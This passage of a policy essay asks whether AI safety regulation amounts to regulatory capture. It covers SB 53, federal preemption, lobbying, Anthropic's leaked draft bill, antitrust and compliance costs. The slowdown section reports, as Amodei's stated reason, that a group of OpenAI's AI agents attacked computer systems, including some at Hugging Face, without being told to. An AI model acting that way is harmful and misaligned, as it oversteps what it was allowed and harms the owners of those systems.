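Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because the law exempted companies with revenue under $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should reduce the burden on smaller companies not working on the most advanced models.

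The exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 shuts out start-ups, but a weaker one to Sacks's broader complaint, because dozens of states were considering AI bills of all kinds, many of them unrelated to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). A small company that sells hiring software might have to follow several of these at once. However, Sacks offered no evidence that Anthropic was behind those other bills.

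In June 2026, Anthropic asked for more than transparency. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI was moving too fast for political institutions. It proposed compulsory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and said the government should be able to block models that failed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

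Fortune (2026) reported that in August Sacks called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China's developers faced no such delay. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compared the plan to a drug company designing the approval process for cheap generic versions of its own drugs.

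This criticism is more serious than the one about SB 53. Requiring approval before release can delay a product, which none of the state transparency laws do. A power to block models also affects companies differently depending on how they sell them. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls and can switch a model off. A company that lets people download its models can't recall the copies, so a regulator would have to be surer about them in advance. There is a respectable safety argument for treating the two differently, and doing so would also help Anthropic commercially. As with the Sunday alcohol laws, legislators can't tell from Anthropic's motive whether the rule is a good one.

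### Overriding the states

Many AI companies and investors have asked Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that a start-up can follow one set of rules more easily than fifty. Supporters of statewide ride-hailing rules made a similar argument. Critics reply that Congress has passed almost nothing to replace the state laws, so overriding them would leave almost no rules.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a large budget bill. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that the ban was too blunt. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again late that year and failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order that can't cancel state laws by itself but told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

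By 2026 the debate was mostly about what Congress would offer in exchange for overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would override state laws on frontier models but require independent evaluators to assess the companies. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the act includes standards and licences for the evaluators. Congress had not passed it by early December.

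The votes are evidence that the industry does not always get what it wants. Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all favoured some form of federal override, but the Senate rejected the ban almost unanimously. It is still unclear whether the companies have lost or are waiting for another chance.

### Lobbying and election money

According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington more than doubled between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to slightly more than OpenAI's over the same period. Meta spent over $24 million in 2024, though that total also covers lobbying on other issues, from privacy to tax.

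Election spending has been larger. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It opposes candidates who support strict state laws. An early target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI said that the company itself was not funding the group. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Earle's later report put Anthropic's spending at $40 million.

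The two sides want opposite things from Congress, which makes it difficult to talk about capture by "the AI industry", though capture could still happen through either side. Nobody has yet measured whether this money changed any votes, and the research on the 2009 climate bill shows how hard that would be. Candidates may also attract money because of views on AI they already hold.

### A proposed slowdown and antitrust law

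In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond testing and argued that companies should slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems, including some at Hugging Face, without being told to. He said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and he wanted governments to require this of other companies. As a next step, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. He acknowledged that some of this was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

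American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If four AI companies agreed not to release better models for six months, they might use the time to make their models safer, but none would have to worry about another overtaking it, and customers would wait longer for improvements. A court might treat the agreement as a cartel. A government can impose the same delay by law without the companies agreeing to anything, much as Texas limited the output of oil wells.

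Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, a few days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

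That may be hard to prove, because courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, not just of rivals saying similar things. The danger the suit describes in a waiver is real, though. Once competitors can meet to discuss the pace of development, outsiders can't easily know that they are discussing only safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies could lawfully discuss.

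Karpf objected more simply that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He did not rule out that Amodei's concern was genuine, but argued that the industry should not police itself. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) also called for regulation that did not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026), written from the political right, called big business "the father of the regulations", which had no need to capture them because it controlled them from the start.

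A slowdown does not obviously help the leading company. A limit on only the most advanced models would let other companies catch up, while a limit on everyone would keep companies in their current order. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, so he seems to have had something closer to the second in mind. Stigler's work on regulation gives more reason to worry about that version.

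### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Safety advocates attacked the bill as too weak, which would be a surprising criticism if the company were trying to regulate its rivals out of business.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. If testers concluded that a model would probably enable a cyberattack costing $400 million, the government could not block the model under the draft.

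Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and the companies they evaluated could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits, Hashim reports. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

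The draft would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI, including the Illinois law that Anthropic had helped pass. Calvin thought the draft would make it even harder for a court to stop a dangerous model. Hashim did find some parts stronger than the FRONTIER Act, such as the rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft. He said the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see them in that form. The $1 billion and 50-person limits came straight from California law. He argued that the power to stop a model was substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse,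 and he promised to rewrite the section on state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same promise.

In California's SB 53, the limits help define which risks a company must describe and plan for, whereas the draft used them to determine when the government could act. A high limit does less damage in a disclosure law than in an emergency power. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who wants stricter regulation, made the related objection that if a danger can't be undone, the government should be able to take the model down first and argue in court afterwards.

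Hashim thought the draft showed Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. He and Mowshowitz both suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself from a government that had already treated it badly. If they were right, and the draft would have harmed the public, it was an attempt at corrosive capture. But it would have protected Anthropic's competitors just as much, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory that the company wants heavy regulation in order to crush them.

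It is not clear how seriously Anthropic meant the draft. In October a spokesperson told Politico that it represented the company's proposals and that "we believe Congress should act on" them. In December Amodei said that the text was not even a first draft of a full bill, that the company should not have packaged it to look like one, and that its section on state laws was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he thought his team had gone beyond what congressional offices had asked for. He had not read the text, which supports his claim that it was a minor project, but the people who received it had good reason to think that Anthropic wanted what it had sent them.

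### The proposals of November and December

At the end of November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined five elements for a law: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and slower frontier development when safety requires it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) said that the proposals had met a cold reception outside Anthropic.

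Bullock answered that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about legislation, and that people should now judge the company by its actions. This prompted Amodei's December post. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), which translates the post, reports that he now wants federal law to set mainly a minimum that states can exceed. The October draft had done nearly the opposite for frontier models.

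The post also drew criticism from the other direction. One widely quoted critic, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American law, and said that everything Amodei did was meant to gain control over who could develop AI. Others thought Amodei wanted to suppress open-source models that threaten Anthropic's sales. Fateev's question is worth asking of any company, including the firms that opposed these bills, which were also trying to decide what the law should be. Amodei at least said publicly what he had drafted and whom he had called, which Uber's managers did not do until someone leaked their messages.

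## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

The Washington Examiner article that likened Anthropic's testing plan to a drug company designing the approval process for generics relied on an analogy, as does anyone who says AI companies are behaving like Uber or Exxon. Because the laws on frontier AI are so new, much of the debate depends on such analogies, some of which are much better than others.

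### What a comparison needs

A lesson from one industry applies to another only if both share the feature that produced the result. Virginia's licence fee probably kept small ride-hailing companies out because every company owed the same $100,000 before it had carried a passenger. The companies' use of phone apps did not matter. The lesson would therefore apply to an AI law that charged every developer the same large fee, but not to one that exempted small developers, even if AI companies resemble Uber in other ways.

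Sometimes the result depended on two features at once. American refiners profited from oil import rights because the government gave the rights only to refiners and foreign oil was cheap. Once foreign oil became expensive, the rights were worthless, although refiners still held them.

The precedents are also a biased sample, because people remember the agencies that failed. Suppose 100 agencies rely on experts from the industries they regulate, and ten of them are captured. Someone who studies only those ten will find industry experts in every one and may conclude that relying on them leads to capture, even though the other 90 agencies did the same and were not captured.

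The same problem shows up in Birhane and colleagues' data. They drew 25 of their 100 news articles from a pool chosen for its focus on regulation and capture, and they found capture in all 25. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage, and 11 of those contained none. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. Some of the gap may exist because Reuters writes short reports of events, but the choice of articles clearly made a large difference. The choice of reader also mattered a lot. Two people labelled each article, and before they compared notes they had no label in common for 35 of the 100.

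### The published positions

Birhane and colleagues think the AI industry is repeating what tobacco, drug and oil companies did. Their best parallel is research funding. Large technology companies sponsor the main academic conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one that published the Birhane paper, much as tobacco and oil companies paid for research in their own fields. But the researchers built their list of tactics partly from studies of those older industries, so they were likely to find the same tactics in AI. They also say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. Similar tactics can also produce different results. Tobacco companies tried almost everything on the list and still face advertising bans and high taxes in most rich countries.

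In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson argues that laws about new technology tend to protect the largest companies, which supply the expertise and promote standards that copy their own practices. His main case is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. Legislators rushed it through to head off a privacy ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer, and technology companies lobbied over the text. According to a state assessment, small firms were expected to bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

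Dickinson's conclusion that the alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be" goes further than the case supports. By his account, the companies won exemptions, favourable definitions and narrower protections, but much of that would also help a small company that depends on personal data. The extra burden on small firms came from the fixed cost of complying, and he points to no company that asked for that burden. He also concedes that the law gave people more rights.

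According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that safety rules for AI are especially open to capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few firms hold most of the power. He describes the injustices that captured rules would create and finds existing proposals for preventing them inadequate. These are good reasons to expect some kind of capture, but they don't show which kind to expect, because a company that knows more than its regulator can use the advantage to burden rivals or to loosen its own rules.

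In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball doubts that AI companies will try to shut out rivals, writing that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. His only support is a footnote quoting Lina Khan's 2017 article on how Amazon planned its growth around antitrust law, which is an example of one company avoiding an old law. His claim fits the wider record fairly well for small newcomers, since Uber and Facebook mostly fought rules, but less well for large rivals, since Meta campaigned to make Apple and Google check users' ages.

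Ball worries more about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose work AI may replace. He expects them to press a central AI regulator for rules such as compulsory review by a licensed professional. AI companies would then be in Uber's position, with the professions in that of the taxi owners. This comparison deserves more attention than it gets, because occupational licensing is one of the areas where the evidence best supports Stigler's theory.

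Others think the accusation of capture is itself a lobbying tool. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during the British AI summit of 2023, argued that not every safety rule is capture and that challengers were asking for government intervention too. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists in Yandle's story, whose moral case for regulation helps companies that would profit from it.

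The story of Baptists and bootleggers fits lobbying against AI regulation just as well, with start-ups as the Baptists and their investor as the bootlegger. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In one year, the group signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other bills. One contract included a plan to recruit people to "champion responsible AI".

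### Six mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Earlier case | What is similar in AI | What is different | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fees | Virginia's $100,000 ride-hailing licence | Audits and paperwork cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one | Frontier laws exempt smaller firms, and computing costs far more than compliance | Firms that drop a model, or hold down sales, and can show that the law was the reason |
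| Model bills that industry helped to write | Ride-hailing insurance terms | Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill | AI companies lobby against one another | Clauses in a final law that match a company's draft |
| Preemption | Texas overriding Austin's fingerprint checks | Companies want federal law to override state AI laws | Texas had replacement rules, while Congress has passed almost none | A comparison of the federal rules with the state rules they cancel |
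| Rules that match large firms' practice | $1 million of insurance, which Uber and Lyft already carried | Laws require safety plans like those the largest developers already had | Some developers cannot adopt the practice at any price | Whether regulators accept other ways of reaching the same level of safety |
| Reliance on industry expertise | Offshore drilling standards | Developers know their models better than officials do | Universities, non-profits and government institutes also test models | Whether officials can check a company's claim and reject it |
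| Support for a rule expected to fail | Exxon and the carbon tax | Companies endorse federal laws that Congress may never pass | Some state laws that AI companies endorsed did pass | Private messages, and the company's position once a bill has the votes |

The lesson about fixed fees applies least well to the frontier AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that neither California's law nor New York's applies to small developers. Licences also did the most damage in industries that were cheap to enter. Anyone with a car could drive a taxi, so the cap on permits was the main obstacle. But competing with the leading AI developers takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, whatever the law requires.

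Ball expects a capability that is expensive today to cost a tenth as much within about a year, and warns that a law aimed at the most advanced models will gradually apply to smaller firms. The revenue test in the California and New York laws avoids most of this problem, because cheaper computing does not raise a start-up's revenue above $500 million.

Large firms do not always welcome thresholds. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) urged European legislators to reject a special tier for general-purpose systems "at scale". Google might have opposed the tier to shift costs onto small rivals, or simply to face fewer rules itself. The paper warned of too many overlapping obligations, which fits the second explanation better.

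Model bills and preemption were powerful in ride-hailing partly because Uber and Lyft wanted nearly the same things. In AI, by contrast, rivals and safety groups attacked Anthropic's draft bill as soon as it leaked. Disagreement among companies gives legislators more information and makes it harder to arrange a deal at the public's expense. The points on which the companies agree therefore need the closest scrutiny. The clearest is some form of federal override of state law, which Google, Meta and OpenAI have favoured and Anthropic's draft contained.

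Rules that copy the leading firms' practices are the most plausible way for regulation to create a barrier to entry in AI. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote reassuringly that it would "not require many changes" from what most AI companies were already doing. A critic could cite the same statement as evidence that the leading companies got a law that placed no burden on them.

The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the US government accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after the company had demonstrated its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests so the model can refuse them. He thinks this approach will never work for open models. Ball explains that people with a copy of a model can remove its safeguards, often with little computing power. A new ride-hailing company could at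 least buy the same insurance as Uber, but developers of open models may have no similar way to comply.

But the safeguard also protects people who never chose to use the model, such as the victims of a cyberattack. If no developer can make an open model equally safe, the burden on open developers may be justified, and how much the public loses depends on how large the danger is. Capture theory can't estimate that danger, but it can suggest testing the rule's design by asking whether the law requires a result or the method that one company happens to use.

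The closest AI parallel to the oil quotas involves foreign competition. A footnote in *Law Proofing the Future* reports that in March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House science office that the Chinese company DeepSeek was "state-controlled" and recommended that the government ban its models. Like the oil producers, OpenAI had a national-security argument and stood to gain from restricting a competitor. The details of a ban would again help to separate the security concern from the commercial interest. A worry that Americans' data will reach China justifies restricting an app that sends data there, but it is a weak reason to ban a copy of the model that an American company runs on its own computers. A worry about hidden flaws in the model would justify a wider ban.

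The lesson about regulators relying on industry expertise carries over well. Every threshold based on the amount of computing needs an agreed way to count it, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found that the only open guidelines for this came from an industry body. The offshore drilling agency likewise borrowed its technical rules from the oil industry's trade group. AI regulators have more outside experts to turn to, though many outside evaluators depend on the companies for access.

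Exxon's support for a carbon tax is a reason to be cautious about any company that endorses a law Congress will not pass. It is a poor guide to the state AI laws, because a company that supports one of those has to comply with it. KPMG notes that the Illinois law, which Anthropic backed, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which goes beyond what California and New York require. OpenAI's 2023 licensing proposal looks more like the carbon tax, but nobody has published a document in which OpenAI says it expected the idea to fail.

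### What compliance costs

The comparison with Virginia depends on how large an AI law's costs are relative to a developer's other spending. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the RAISE Act and estimate how much work it would create for a frontier developer. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He assessed the June 2025 version, which included outside audits and covered models that cost at least $100 million to train.

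The dollar cost of these hours depends on who does the work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) uses an average wage of $56.40 an hour for office, compliance and legal staff from a California study, which put lawyers alone at $100.61. It also cites a market rate of $395 an hour for a contract software engineer. At $56.40 an hour, the lowest estimate of first-year hours comes to about $60,000. The highest estimate comes to about $283,000 if lawyers do all the work and $1.1 million if contractors do.

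The table shows what that means for four developers. The spending figures are round numbers for illustration, and the third row assumes that a company spends about as much as it earns.

| Developer | Yearly spending | $60,000 | $283,000 | $1.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, if the law covered it | $2 million | 3% | 14% | 55% |
| Just above the 2025 bill's threshold | $100 million | 0.06% | 0.28% | 1.1% |
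| Just above the current threshold | $500 million | 0.012% | 0.057% | 0.22% |
| One of the largest | $10 billion | 0.0006% | 0.0028% | 0.011% |

The rules take up 20 times as large a share of costs for the firm just above the current threshold as for the largest developer, but that share is still only 0.06%. Few companies would abandon a $500 million business to save so little. The start-up's figures show the burden that the exemption prevents.

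The hours could easily be wrong because they came from language models, and Rinehart says their wide range shows how unpredictable the law could be. The wages are also low for people who understand frontier models. Official estimates aren't much better. Federal officials estimated that a proposed AI reporting rule would take each company about 333 hours, while the three models Rinehart tried gave estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140. The Government Accountability Office once found one official paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. But even if the $283,000 figure is ten times too low, the cost for the firm at the current threshold is under 0.6%.

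Delay could cost far more than paperwork. The 2025 bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a company expects a new model to earn $120 million a year, a one-month delay would cost it $10 million in sales, about 35 times the $283,000. So compliance cost is a weak objection to a law that requires published safety plans, but a much stronger one to a law that requires approval before release.

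European estimates for general-purpose models are similarly small. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, even under the strictest rules then proposed. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that the Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, but that estimate dates from 2021, before the main debate over general-purpose models, when the draft mostly covered uses of AI such as hiring.

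Rules about uses reach small sellers and their customers, which is also what caused the damage in Virginia. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that such rules can be as onerous as rules about models, and often more so.

### Safeguards

Legislators have relied mainly on thresholds, which protect small firms but somewhat reduce safety. Licence fees that rise with a company's size also protect small firms. Virginia let companies choose a cheaper licence fee from 2017, but Uber and Lyft already had most of the passengers by then, so what happened afterwards does not show how many rivals a cheap licence would have attracted at the start.

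Disclosure rules have a longer record. Birhane and colleagues recommend binding rules for contacts between government and industry, an idea they take from campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty already requires governments to protect health policy from the industry, though countries apply it unevenly. Its stricter measures, which keep contact to a minimum, suit AI badly because officials who want to know what an unreleased model can do have to ask its developer. Health officials don't need much help from tobacco companies to regulate cigarettes.

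Publishing officials' contacts with companies is more realistic, but disclosure shows who had access without changing who gets it. The European Commission's register revealed that most of its senior members' meetings on AI in 2023 were with companies and their associations. Informal contact is also easy to leave out, as Macron's missing diary entries and Neelie Kroes's quiet calls for Uber showed.

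Governments could also pay for their own expertise, fund researchers who take no industry money, and provide them with public computing. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. Ball writes that the British and American AI safety institutes hired able staff despite government pay. But he also notes that the US agency enforcing export controls on AI chips has old software and too little money, despite support from both parties. A levy on AI companies would give a regulator steadier income. That income should not depend on how many models the regulator approves, because this could discourage it from delaying models, just as the offshore drilling agency had reason to avoid delaying wells that brought in revenue.

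Ball's answer is to end the government's monopoly on regulating. The government would license several private regulators. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by customers. *Both eyes open* (2023), which studies a similar scheme, argues that many private regulators would be harder to capture than one public agency, but it does not model capture or claim to solve it. The danger is that developers will shop for the most lenient regulator, a concern critics also raised about the paid evaluators in Anthropic's draft. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they would have to be strong, because the protection from lawsuits makes a lenient regulator attractive.

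AI might also reduce the fixed compliance costs that favour large firms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests writing rules that take effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work. Automation could help a small company with reports and record-keeping, but it would not shorten a compulsory delay. A rule that takes effect only once AI improves may also come too late to prevent the danger it was written for.

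The safeguard with the best evidence behind it is for a regulator to check whom its own rules keep out and publish the answer. Virginia's motor vehicle department did this with its fee and got the fee changed. New York's law creates an oversight office, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). That office could similarly track how many developers the law covers, what they spend on complying, and which companies say they stayed out because of it.
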